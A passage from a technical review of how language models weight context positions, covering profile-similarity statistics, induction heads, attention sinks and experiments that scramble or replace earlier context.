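In the natural text, importance falls towards the middle of the window and then rises again. In the scrambled text it does the opposite over the first eight positions, and the primacy fraction is 0.05 instead of 0.10. A researcher interested in primacy would call these profiles different, yet their Pearson correlation is about 0.99 over the whole window, compared with about −0.48 over the first eight positions.

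This happens because the Pearson correlation multiplies one profile's distance from its mean by the other's at each position, then adds up the products and rescales the sum. Position 10 is 0.45 above the mean in both profiles, so its product is 0.2025. The products for all ten positions add up to 0.2271, so position 10 accounts for 89 per cent of the sum.

Psychologists met this problem when they compared personality profiles. Two people's profiles may correlate highly just because both resemble the average person's. *A More Complete Picture of Personality* recommends separating the part of a profile that follows the average from the part that is distinctive. *Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being* does this by subtracting the average score for each trait before correlating two partners' profiles. *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, which examined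 43 measures, advises against relying on the Pearson correlation because it is very sensitive to certain artefacts. It suggests more robust alternatives such as the Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order. For the two invented profiles, the Spearman correlation is about 0.28.

Subtracting an average would suit the language model data well. For each layer, a researcher could average the profiles of the seven natural texts other than "Pie Man", subtract that average from the profiles of "Pie Man" and its shuffled copy, and compare the results. If both profiles differ from the average in the same way, the story's vocabulary is a likely reason, because both texts have the same words. If only the shuffled copy's profile differs, word order must matter. The average has to come from other texts because subtracting the mean of the two profiles from each of them would leave exact opposites.

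The peak of 0.55 is an assumption and is probably too high for the early layers, where positions 9 and 10 together receive only 0.3 to 0.4. If the natural profile in an early layer is (.13 .09 .08 .07 .07 .08 .08 .09 .12 .19), and the scrambled profile differs from it by the same amounts as in the table, the correlation is about 0.82. A correlation above 0.99 in a layer like this would mean that the profiles have nearly the same shape. Rahimi and colleagues report values above 0.99 for early layers too, which is their best evidence that the profiles survive scrambling. For late layers, we can conclude little from the same figure except that both profiles have a high last position.

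Another possible weakness, which matters less, is that the paper doesn't make clear which pairs of profiles its average correlation covers. It could cover only pairs that include the shuffled text, or all pairs among the nine texts. Only 8 of those 36 pairs include the shuffled text, so the average could hide a weaker match there, but not a very poor one. Even if the 28 natural pairs matched perfectly, the other 8 would have to average at least 0.955 to give an overall average of 0.99. The repeat with 50-word windows used only three texts, so two of the three pairs include the shuffled story, and those two must average at least 0.985.

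However, only one of the 36 pairs, "Pie Man" and its shuffled copy, compares two texts with the same words. That comparison deserves to be reported separately, with the difference in importance at each position. It could be compared with the difference between the first and second halves of the original story. If the profiles of the original and shuffled texts differ no more than those of the two halves, shuffling has no detectable effect on the profile.

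### The case for a stable pattern

The design takes two necessary precautions that these objections don't undermine. The moving window balances the words across positions, and the shuffle breaks most of the links between the word in tenth place and the target.

The pattern also recurs in models that differ in size and in how they encode position, and across stories, encyclopedia articles and scientific prose, which have quite different vocabularies and sentence structures. If the profile in the early layers depended strongly on content, it should show some variation across these texts, but the correlations in those layers are high enough that there can be little.

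Work on attention weights makes a stable pattern plausible as well. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) approximates attention in the first layer of GPT-2 Small as the product of a position factor and a content factor, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Depending on the head, the position factor favours nearby positions, fades slowly with distance, or is roughly equal everywhere. It changes only a little with the token from which the head attends, so each head has a positional preference that is largely independent of the text. But a strong enough match between two words can still make the content factor outweigh this preference. The analysis is also limited to one layer of one model.

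Rahimi and colleagues go too far when they treat stability under scrambling as evidence that the pattern isn't specific to their method. They used conductance for both texts, so a bias in the measure would appear in both profiles, as it clearly does in the last layer. Testing whether the pattern depends on the method requires a different measure, and the results of Proietti and colleagues suggest that it partly does, at least for primacy.

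It also matters which token's logit the researchers measured. They define $f$ as the logit for the next-token prediction, which could mean the word that actually comes next or the model's top choice. In the shuffled example *sold his the so chess brother my money needed he*, the actual next word is "board", but the model's top choice would probably be a verb, because a verb usually follows "he". The model picks its top choice to fit the last word, so the two would be closely related even in shuffled text. If $f$ is the top choice's logit, scrambling would leave much of the content-driven influence at position 10 in place, and the recency peak could survive for that reason. This explanation fails if $f$ is the logit of the actual next word.

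### Splitting scores into position, word and interaction

A profile is an average over hundreds of words, so it can't show whether the importance of a position depends on which word stands there. Suppose a window has only three positions. If one word scores (.2 .3 .5) in them and another scores (0 .3 .7), their average profile is (.1 .3 .6). Two words that both score (.1 .3 .6) have the same average profile, even though the importance of a position depends on the word only in the first pair.

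Statisticians have a standard way to keep these cases apart, the two-way analysis of variance. For one layer, it writes each score as a sum of four parts:

$$C_{w,p} = m + a_p + b_w + g_{w,p}$$

- $m$ is the average of all the scores.
- $a_p$ is the position part, the amount by which the average score at position $p$ differs from $m$.
- $b_w$ is the word part, the amount by which word $w$'s average over all positions differs from $m$. If "chess" scores higher than "of" wherever it stands, the difference appears here.
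- $g_{w,p}$ is the interaction, whatever remains. It is positive if a word matters more at a position than its own average and the position's average would predict.

In both pairs of words, $m$ is one third, the position part is about (−.23 −.03 .27) and the word part is zero. The pair with identical scores has no interaction. In the other pair, the interaction is (.1 0 −.1) for one word and (−.1 0 .1) for the other, and it accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in the scores.

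A positional importance profile contains only the constant $m$ and the position part $a_p$. Rahimi and colleagues find the same profile in natural and shuffled text, which shows that $a_p$ is stable, but not how large it is compared with the word part and the interaction, or whether shuffling changes either of those. "Positional allocation is not driven by linguistic structure" is a fair summary for the average word in an early layer, but a particular word might differ a lot from the average.

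The paper's own results suggest that importance also has a word part and an interaction part. Function words have higher recency fractions than content words, so the effect of position depends on the type of word, which is an interaction. The earlier version of the paper found that content words have higher average importance, which belongs to the word part. The profiles therefore cannot fully describe how importance is distributed, at least in natural text.

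The published analysis doesn't show whether function words still have higher recency fractions in shuffled text, because Rahimi and colleagues left the shuffled story out when they compared word types. Shuffling doesn't change a word's type, so the comparison would have been easy to run. If function words still had higher recency fractions after shuffling, the reason would lie in the words themselves, for example in the strong expectation of a noun that "the" creates in any context. If the difference between word types disappeared, it would depend on natural word order.

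A closely related study, *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023), splits the hidden vectors of several models into an overall mean, a position part, a part for each passage of text and a remainder. In every model examined, the position part lay mostly within a few dimensions, and it usually formed a smooth curve. Its size relative to the whole differed widely between models, so comparing only its shape could make them seem to treat position more similarly than they do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the relative size averaged over the layers was 0.84 in GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2, all measured on the same collection of web pages. In Llama 2 it also varied with the text, from 0.07 on Wikipedia articles to 0.21 on computer code.

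Some of the gap between GPT-2 and Llama 2 is unsurprising, because GPT-2 uses absolute position encoding and Llama 2 uses rotary. A large position part in the hidden vectors also needn't mean a large effect on the prediction. Still, the numbers are a good reason to ask how large a position effect is, as well as what shape it has. The same profile could account for 80 per cent of the variation in conductance at some layer, and so describe most of what happens there, or for 10 per cent, and be a stable but minor feature.

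Splitting the scores does not by itself separate the influence of position from that of content. In natural text, most words score higher at position 10 because they are next to the target there. This advantage raises the column average and so becomes part of $a_p$. Shuffling removes most of this advantage, provided the logit is that of the actual next word. If the model uses position the same way in natural and shuffled text, the change in $a_p$ estimates how much the advantage contributed.

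The interaction is also hard to estimate from a single text, because each word occupies each position exactly once, with one set of neighbours and one target. A high score for "chess" at position 10 may come from a lasting tendency of that word, from its neighbours in that window or from the target "board", and $g_{w,p}$ combines all three. With 100 shuffled copies of "Pie Man", nearly every word would occupy each position about 100 times, with different neighbours and targets. Averaging over the copies would leave the tendencies of the word itself, and the spread around that average would show the effect of neighbours and targets.

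Rahimi and colleagues could run a first version of this test on scores they already have, since their method stores one for every word, layer and position. They could report how much of the variation belongs to $a_p$, $b_w$ and $g_{w,p}$ in "Pie Man" and in its shuffled copy. If the interaction $g_{w,p}$ shrank after shuffling while $a_p$ kept its shape and size, the case for a position effect independent of content would be considerably stronger. If the interaction stayed just as large, the words would still be affecting the scores in ways the profile doesn't capture, and the profile's stability would be weaker evidence about what drives the model's predictions.

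## What position effects remain when the context is random tokens?

The shuffled "Pie Man" still has the vocabulary of a single story, and Rahimi and colleagues shuffled it only once. A stronger control draws the tokens at random and averages the results over many draws. Recency and primacy both appear under this control, but in the main experiments they affect how strongly a model copies from different parts of the context, and that copying depends on which tokens the context contains. The best evidence for an effect of position alone is the attention sink at the first token, though it has exceptions.

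### Why researchers average over many draws

One random sequence is a poor control because a model assigns "the" a higher probability than "velvet" in almost any context, and it associates "chess" with "board". If "the" happens to come fifth, the fifth position will seem to have an effect that actually comes from the word. Over thousands of random sequences, "the" appears in every position equally often. The model's preferences for particular tokens then raise the average for every position by the same amount, so they can't explain a difference between positions.

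Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) apply this method to seven models in *Beyond Semantics*. They say they want to hold token preferences constant across positions, not remove them. In their first experiment, they average over 5,000 prompts per condition, which reduces the random error to about a seventieth of that for a single prompt.

In natural text, the last word is usually the most informative. Random draws also remove this problem, because no token is more closely related to its neighbours than any other unless the researchers deliberately make it so.

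### One prompt worked by hand

Each prompt in Experiment 1 contains one randomly chosen token, the anchor, several times. A gap of random tokens follows each occurrence except the last, which ends the prompt. The anchor never appears inside a gap, and no token appears twice in the same gap. Here is a small version with three occurrences before the final one and gaps of three tokens. The probabilities are invented.

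| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | chess | river | seven | board | chess | copper | soft | lamp | chess | onion | green | tax | chess |
| Probability of coming next (%) | – | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.0 | – | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |

The bottom row is what the researchers record. In symbols, it is

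$$\pi_t = p(x_t \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the whole prompt, $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the probability that the model will produce that same token next.

"Board" scores highest here because of its association with "chess". In the next prompt the anchor might be "garden" and the token at position 3 "Lisbon", so the peak at position 3 disappears from the average. The peaks at positions 1, 5 and 9 would remain if the model tends to repeat whatever followed the anchor before. Bajaj and colleagues call the tokens at these positions the +1 tokens. They average 0.4 per cent in the example, against 0.1 per cent for ordinary gap tokens, and this difference measures copying. The differences among the three +1 tokens, which score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 per cent, measure the effect of position on copying.

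Rahimi and colleagues measured layer conductance, which estimates how much each position contributes to a prediction, whereas $\pi_t$ is the chance that the model repeats the token at that position. For example, "river" could change the prediction a good deal without being a likely next word.

### Seven models, several patterns

Four of the seven models are transformers trained to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The other three are Mamba-130M, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B, which Bajaj and colleagues group as state-space models. A state-space model reads one token at a time and compresses everything so far into a fixed-size memory. RecurrentGemma also uses some attention over recent text, so the two Mamba models are a better test of what happens without attention.

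The researchers used 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 occurrences of the anchor with gaps of ten tokens, and also tried gaps of 20 and 30 tokens with ten occurrences. All seven models gave the +1 tokens more probability than their neighbours. But they disagreed about which occurrence to copy from:

- Mistral favoured late occurrences.
- Falcon-Mamba favoured early ones.
- RecurrentGemma produced a U-shaped curve.
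- Gemma's peak was in the middle of the prompt with few occurrences and moved towards the end with more.

No pattern separated the transformers from the other models. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that attention sinks may strengthen primacy in transformers, but Falcon-Mamba has no attention and still shows primacy, so primacy must have at least one other cause.

Gemma's peak moved when the number of repetitions changed, which also changed the length of the prompt. The tokens were random throughout, so their meaning can't explain the shift. This suggests that a model's positional preference may not be fixed.

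With three occurrences of the anchor, the +1 tokens get probabilities of roughly 0.25 to 0.3 per cent in Llama and roughly 5 to 15 per cent in Gemma. With 40, they get about half a per cent or less in every model. Splitting the same amount of copying among 40 occurrences instead of three would cut each probability by a factor of about 13, but Gemma's falls by a factor of several hundred. This larger drop is more likely to occur because a different token follows the anchor each time, so the evidence for copying weakens as occurrences accumulate.

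### Five episodes in a long prompt

In Experiment 2, the correct prediction depends on one place in the context. Each prompt contains five episodes of three tokens: a cue unique to that episode, an anchor shared by all five, and a target. If each letter stands for a token, the episodes might be BAH, CAF, XAM, GAD and RAP, with 200 random tokens between consecutive episodes. If the prompt ends in XA, the model should predict M. The researchers tested each of the five places and averaged the results over 500 reshufflings of the random tokens.

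Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and RecurrentGemma gave the correct target the highest probability in most places. The two Mamba models were less reliable, particularly when the episode was near the end. Targets from the other four episodes often had small peaks too, because they also followed the shared anchor.

The detailed results fit a recency effect better than the "lost in the middle" effect described in the abstract, which reports that retrieval is reliably weakest in the middle of the prompt. In Llama, Mistral, Qwen and RecurrentGemma, the correct target generally had a higher peak for late episodes than for early ones, and in the transformers its probability roughly doubled from the first episode to the last.

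All seven models have nine billion parameters or fewer. Li and colleagues found pronounced position bias mainly in models below 32 billion parameters, so these patterns may be weaker in larger models.

### How induction heads copy

Transformers do much of this copying with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes the mechanism in two steps, which are easy to follow in the chess prompt:

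1. In an early layer, a "previous-token" head attends from each position to the one before it and records which token it found. The vector for "river" now also contains the information "preceded by chess".
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the final "chess" and looks for positions with that record. It finds "river", "copper" and "onion", and raises their probability.

The first step depends only on position, while the second depends on a match between two tokens. The second step would work equally well for "chess", "of" or a fragment of computer code.

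To find induction heads, researchers feed the model a random sequence twice in a row. A head's induction score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy. *What Survives the Reset* uses sequences of 128 tokens, for which the chance score is about 0.008. An untrained model scores about 0.006, so training produces the heads.

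Bajaj and colleagues ranked the heads in each transformer by induction score and disabled the top 1, 10, 50 or 100. For comparison, they disabled equal numbers of random heads from outside the top 100. Disabling the induction heads lowered the probability of the +1 tokens more than disabling random heads did in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and number of heads. The median difference was 0.000035, and the largest was 0.000226, in Llama with 100 heads disabled. In Mistral, disabling 100 induction heads lowered the average probability of these tokens by about 0.00006, at most a few per cent of its value. These results alone don't justify calling the heads critical.

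*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, gives stronger evidence. The group put 500 common words in random order, repeated the middle word at the end, and averaged the results over 5,000 orders. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that each instruction-trained model gave to the word that had followed the repeated word the first time.

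| Model | 1 induction head disabled | 100 induction heads disabled | 1 random head disabled | 100 random heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4.30 | 1.42 | 4.37 | 6.87 |
| Qwen | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Gemma | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Llama hardly copied in the first place. In the other three models, disabling induction heads cut the copying by more than half, while disabling random heads increased it. The result is less clear for the version of Gemma without instruction training, because disabling 100 random heads also cut its copying, from 7.1 to 0.5 per cent.

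The researchers then gave Llama and Qwen a prompt containing 14-letter lists, each followed by an exact copy, and then a new list to copy. Llama's probability of continuing with the correct next letter fell from 0.98 to 0.28 with 50 induction heads disabled, compared with 0.90 with 50 random heads disabled. Qwen's fell from 0.97 to zero with the induction heads disabled, compared with 1.00 with the random heads disabled. Disabling 100 heads of either kind made performance collapse in both models, so the contrast holds only for moderate damage.

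State-space models have no attention heads, so *Beyond Semantics* disabled channels, which are individual dimensions of the model's internal vectors. Disabling the 5 per cent of channels with the highest scores cut copying in Experiment 1 by 98 per cent in Mamba and 93 per cent in Falcon-Mamba. Disabling random channels cut it by 6 and 11 per cent. This comparison favours the high-scoring channels, because the paper selected them by how strongly they affected the probability of the +1 token.

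### The anchor is a content cue

Bajaj and colleagues' experiments measure an interaction between position and content. Their paper concludes that any position-dependent effect in this design comes purely from temporal structure. That is fair for differences between the +1 tokens, which are equally informative on average. But the model treats those tokens specially only because each one followed the anchor. "River", "copper" and "onion" would lose their advantage if the final "chess" were replaced with "garden". Content therefore drives their influence, and position only makes it stronger or weaker.

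The follow-up comes closer to isolating position, because 498 of its 500 words are neither the repeated word nor its successor. The probabilities of these 498 words were nearly flat across the list. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma they rose slightly towards the end, with no comparable rise at the start. So without a cue to copy, position has only a small effect on which earlier word a model predicts. Disabling heads of either kind tended to increase the recency effect, which suggests that induction heads do not cause it.

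This doesn't contradict the large recency fractions that Rahimi and colleagues reported, because those fractions measure influence on the prediction, not the chance of repeating a word. Testing whether their result holds for random tokens would require computing layer conductance on such sequences, preferably without a repeated anchor.

### Temporal patterns in attention

Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, had earlier looked for position effects in the attention scores themselves. They trained small and medium versions of GPT-2, then gave the models the 500 most frequent tokens of the training data in random order, followed by the same sequence again. For each head, they measured how much a token in the second copy attended to tokens at various distances from its match in the first, and averaged the results over ten random orders.

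In the models trained on Wikipedia text, heads near the input mostly showed recency and primacy. Heads near the output combined recency with a preference for tokens just after the match. To measure that preference, the researchers removed the recency trend and fitted an exponential curve:

$$a\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here $t$ is the number of tokens after the match, $a$ is the height of the curve at the match, and $\tau$ sets how far the preference extends. In GPT-2 small, $\tau$ averaged 3.1 tokens, so the preference had fallen to about 38 per cent of $a$ three tokens past the match.

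When the researchers doubled the strength of the positional encoding, the slope of the recency trend in these heads rose from 0.0029 to 0.0053. The slope was zero when they removed the encoding, though some other heads kept a weak recency effect. The neat trend may partly result from the small dataset. In models trained on one or ten billion tokens of web text, attention varied with distance in more complicated ways, and the researchers didn't try to fit a slope.

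They also found that disabling the roughly 5 per cent of heads with the highest induction scores eliminated the preference for the +1 token in the output. But they used only ten random orders, compared with 5,000 in the later studies, and attention scores are an imperfect measure of influence.

### Attention sinks on random tokens

The attention sink needs no anchor, which makes it a cleaner test. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention on average:

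$$\alpha_1 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i,1} > 0.3$$

$A_{i,1}$ is the attention from position $i$ to the first position, and $T$ is the length of the sequence. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink for natural text, random tokens, and a single random token repeated throughout.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
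| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Most attention sinks still appear when the context is random tokens, so they can't depend on the meaning of the text. Each ten-word window used by Rahimi and colleagues begins with a new first token, which probably becomes a sink whether the story is natural or shuffled. If so, a small primacy effect in both cases would be unsurprising, although sink tokens have short value vectors, which limits how much they contribute.

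The last column is harder to explain if the model just recognises the first position by its number. The Mistral and LLaMA models use rotary encoding, so position enters only when the model compares queries with keys. If every token is the same, all the value vectors in the first layer are identical, and any weighted average of them is that same vector. Every position therefore ends up with the same vector as the first, and the sink spreads over all of them. GPT-2 adds a different vector to each position at the start, so its first position remains distinct.

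### How a model recognises position zero

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, trace the sink to the causal mask. The first position, numbered zero, can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. When the tokens vary, every later position averages several vectors that point in different directions, which makes its output shorter.

Their simplified model gives the expected squared length of the attention output $c$:

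$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

The $p_i$ are the attention weights, and $\alpha$ is how closely the value vectors, all of length 1, align with a shared direction. At position zero the only weight is 1, so the length is 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a later position spreads its attention equally over four tokens, the squared length is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.44, so the length is about 0.66. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the measured average length falls similarly, from 0.87 at position zero to 0.73 at position 4 and 0.59 at position 64.

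The parts of each layer that process positions separately then detect and amplify this difference. Within two layers, the vector at position zero becomes very large and points in nearly the same direction regardless of the token, which gives later heads a stable target. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which blocking a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything earlier was enough to turn it into a sink. This is good evidence that a token becomes a sink because it can't attend to earlier tokens, not because of its position number.

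Peng and colleagues removed the special marker that many models place at the start of a text. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's heads with a sink fell only from 93.7 to 89.4 per cent, and it barely changed from the third layer on. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87.5 to 1.9 per cent, so its sink depends almost entirely on the marker. They attribute this to training with a sliding attention window, which leaves the first token outside the window for most of a long text.

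That result is hard to reconcile with the 75 per cent that Gu and colleagues report for Mistral on random tokens. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or included the marker at different times. Anyone who repeats the random-token test should run it both with and without the marker.

### Sinks on particular words

Some sinks stay with a particular token when it moves. *House of Cards* (2024) examined massive activations, the few enormous values in a vector that usually accompany a sink. In Mistral without the start marker, they appeared at the first delimiter, such as a full stop, rather than at the first position. When the researchers moved the marker to the middle or end of the text, the massive activations moved with it.

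*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) offers an explanation of why delimiters become attention sinks. In several heads, full stops and newlines attend almost entirely to themselves, whatever came before. This recreates the isolation of the first position, and the same mechanism turns them into sinks. Their isolation depends on token identity, whereas the causal mask isolates any token at the first position.

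Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, searched 11 model families and found other sinks that form later in the network, mainly in the middle layers. These sinks last for 2 to 22 layers and can occur anywhere in the text. They usually form on tokens with little meaning of their own, such as newlines, commas and single digits. The sinks were common in the larger Qwen models and absent from Llama-3.1. The texts were long solutions to math problems, which may explain the many digits.

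Averaging over random draws would hide all of these. A newline lands in every position equally often, so its sinks spread evenly across positions and leave no peak in the average. To detect them, a researcher has to sort the same data by token as well as by position, and compare the attention position 5 receives when it holds a newline with what it receives when it holds a word like "copper".

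## How much does scrambling the context harm prediction?

Scrambling can also show how much a stretch of context helps a prediction. Researchers leave the tokens nearest the target intact, scramble the earlier ones, and measure how much worse the model predicts the target. They can move the boundary to test different distances. If shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back doesn't worsen the prediction, the model isn't using word order at that distance, though it may still be using the words.

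The usual measure is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual target, averaged over many targets and measured in nats. Halving the probability adds 0.69 nats, so a probability of 20 per cent gives a loss of 1.61 and 10 per cent gives 2.30. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3.00 is a perplexity of about 20, and a rise of 0.04 nats raises perplexity by about 4 per cent.

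### Where word order stops mattering

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known early version of this test on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a fixed-size memory forward. They trained it on *Wall Street Journal* articles or on Wikipedia, and changed the context only at test time. To see how far back the model could use text, they gave it only the most recent tokens. Perplexity came within 1 per cent of its normal value with about 150 tokens of news or 250 of Wikipedia.

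They then scrambled parts of a 300-token context in two ways. In the local test, they shuffled a 20-token stretch at increasing distances from the target. This harmed prediction a lot within the last 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence, and far less beyond that. In the global test, they shuffled or reversed everything beyond a given distance, and the harm disappeared once that distance exceeded 50 tokens. Replacing the same distant text with a random passage still raised the loss, so the LSTM used the words beyond 50 tokens but not their order.

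Content words were more useful to the model than other words. Dropping all the content words more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65 per cent, while dropping the same number of random words raised it by 17 per cent. Beyond 20 tokens, only content words made a sizeable difference. The amount of context the model used also depended on the word it was predicting. It relied on the last 10 tokens to predict a determiner such as "the", but needed more than 200 to predict rare words.

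Rahimi and colleagues used ten-word windows, which fall entirely within the range where Khandelwal and colleagues found word order most important. Shuffling "Pie Man" therefore almost certainly made the models' predictions much worse. The positional importance profiles still kept their shape, which is compatible with worse predictions because a profile measures only each position's share of the importance.

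Early results for transformers were similar. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) shuffled the first 256 tokens of a 512-token text and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the rest. The effect was minimal after 50 intact tokens. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (2021) shuffled text more than 2,000 tokens before the target. This barely changed the overall perplexity, and even lowered it slightly.

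A small group of targets did not follow that average. Tokens that had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens back became harder to predict, whether the researchers shuffled the distant text or replaced it with random tokens. For tokens that the model could copy from distant text, perplexity was 172 with 6,000 tokens shuffled and 174 with 6,000 replaced. For tokens inside words that the tokenizer had split up, shuffling did slightly more harm than replacement (3.8 against 3.7), probably because shuffling scatters the pieces of a word, which may mislead the model more than their absence would.

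### Shuffled context and replaced context

Replacing the context removes both the words and their order, while shuffling it removes only the order. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, compared the two inside an LSTM. Their method also comes from neuroscience, where Honey had worked with Lerner on the scrambled-story experiment. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each with two parts joined by ", and", then kept the second part fixed and replaced the first in turn with 30 random segments from elsewhere in the novel.

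When the second part begins, the value of each unit in the network (a single number in its hidden state) depends on what came before. As the model reads the shared words, the unit's values in the two contexts converge. A unit's timescale is the number of words it takes for the difference to halve. About 70 per cent of the 635 units had a timescale below three words, and about 13 per cent had one above seven.

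Chien and colleagues then shuffled the first part instead of replacing it. Most units had similar timescales either way. A subset, almost all of them long-timescale units, had longer timescales with replacement than with shuffling. The researchers conclude that these units keep information over many tokens only when the earlier text is coherent.

The long timescales could also come from the change in words, since replacing the first part changes its words while shuffling only reorders them. A unit that only records which words have appeared would recover quickly from a shuffle but differ for a long time after a replacement. A third condition with shuffled replacement text could test this. If the long timescales remained, the cause would be the different words and not coherence.

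This experiment measured the activity of units, which can change without any change in the loss. *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (2024) describes a similar approach, shuffling distant tokens and measuring how much a model's internal vectors changed. It found that standard GPT models with similar perplexity can encode quite different amounts of long-range information in their vectors, and that these differences also affected performance on other tasks. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that distant word order has no effect on a model.

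### Lost information or unfamiliar input?

When researchers scramble text only at test time, the loss can rise for two reasons. The scrambled text may contain less information about the target, or the model may handle it badly because it was never trained on such text. Khandelwal and colleagues accepted this mismatch because they wanted to study a normally trained model. They describe their measured losses as upper bounds.

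A comparison in their discussion suggests how large the second cause, unfamiliarity, can be. Their LSTM's perplexity rose by 25 per cent when it was given only 13 tokens of context. Another group trained an LSTM with 13 tokens of context from the start, and its perplexity was only about 8 per cent above that of a model with unlimited context. The two models also differed in how training errors were passed back through time, which may explain part of the gap. Still, unfamiliarity may account for as much as two thirds of the apparent harm.

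O'Connor and Andreas dealt with this by training a separate model on each kind of scrambled context, which is the main methodological advance in this line of work. Shuffled contexts are no longer unfamiliar input for a model trained on millions of them, so if it still predicts worse than a model trained on intact contexts, the shuffle must have removed usable information.

They call what remains "usable information" because a context can contain information that a model can't use. Their example is a password and its hash, a code computed from the password. Very few passwords produce a given hash, so in principle the hash nearly determines the password. But no efficient predictor can recover the password from the hash, so adding the hash to the context doesn't help predict the password.

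All their models had the GPT-2 architecture and started from random weights, and the training text was 103 million words of Wikipedia. One model predicted targets from at most 512 tokens of recent text. A second also received the 512 tokens before those, intact. For each kind of scrambling, a further model received the same 512 older tokens in scrambled form, then a separator, then the intact recent text. The share of usable information that the scrambling removes is

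$$A = \frac{L_{\text{scrambled}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

where each $L$ is the loss on held-out text of the model trained for that condition, averaged over two training runs.

Suppose the loss is 3.20 nats without the older text, 3.00 with it and 3.08 with it shuffled. The older text then lowers the loss by 0.20 nats, and shuffling it raises the loss by 0.08, so shuffling removes 40 per cent of the usable information. A result of 0 per cent would mean the shuffled text is as useful as the original, and 100 per cent would mean it is no better than having no older text.

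### What older text contributes

O'Connor and Andreas report results for two ranges. At mid-range, the target is among the first 256 tokens after the scrambled text. At long range, it is among the next 256, so at least 256 intact tokens separate it from the scrambled text. The table gives the percentage of usable information lost.

| Change to the older text | Mid-range | Long range |
|---|---|---|
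| Shuffle all words | 41 | 84 |
| Shuffle blocks of three words | 31 | 50 |
| Shuffle blocks of three within each sentence | 16 | 35 |
| Shuffle the words inside each block of three | 14 | 41 |
| Shuffle sentence order | 17 | 14 |
| Replace with the preceding 512 tokens | 55 | 69 |

The changed text occupies the same positions in every row, so the differences between rows must come from content, including how words relate to their neighbours. Keeping neighbouring words close together preserves much of the context's value for prediction, and sentence order matters little at either range.

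The last row tests whether older text is useful only because it reveals the topic. The replacement text usually shares the topic, but using it still loses more than half of the information. At long range, it does better than the original words in random order, which suggests that a bag of words from the correct passage isn't much use on its own.

O'Connor and Andreas conclude that order is important very far from the target. This is compatible with the earlier finding that order stops mattering after about 50 tokens, because the two use different scales. O'Connor and Andreas's percentages are shares of the improvement from adding older text, which is small at long range. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4 per cent, or about 0.04 nats. Removing 84 per cent of that improvement raises the loss by about 0.03 nats, which a researcher looking at the total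 loss could reasonably call minimal.

For the same reason, the increase from 41 to 84 per cent doesn't mean that shuffling does more harm at a greater distance. If the older text improved prediction by 0.10 nats at mid-range and 0.04 at long range, shuffling it would remove about 0.04 nats of that improvement at mid-range and 0.03 at long range.

The researchers also deleted words instead of moving them. With only the nouns left, the older text from the running example would become "brother money chess board neighbour". At mid-range, keeping only nouns lost 20 per cent of the usable information, and keeping nouns and verbs lost 13 per cent. Keeping only function words lost considerably more. Keeping only named entities and quantities, such as people, companies and dates, lost 39 per cent at mid-range and 31 per cent at long range, so the older text does more to help prediction than supply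 names to repeat.

At long range, a model that received only the content words predicted better than one that received the full text. Deleting words can't add information, so the improvement must come from the training. O'Connor and Andreas suspect overfitting, in which a model memorises details of its training text that don't help with new text. Their models' perplexity was about 11 per cent worse on new text than on the training text, which is consistent with overfitting. When they filled the space freed by the deleted words with nouns and verbs from further back, usable information rose by 0.2 per cent at mid-range and fell by 0.6 per cent at long range.

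Deleting words tests the effect of content less cleanly than shuffling them. The researchers padded the start of the context to keep its length constant, which moved the remaining words closer to the target. Some of the benefit of keeping only content words could therefore come from their new positions.

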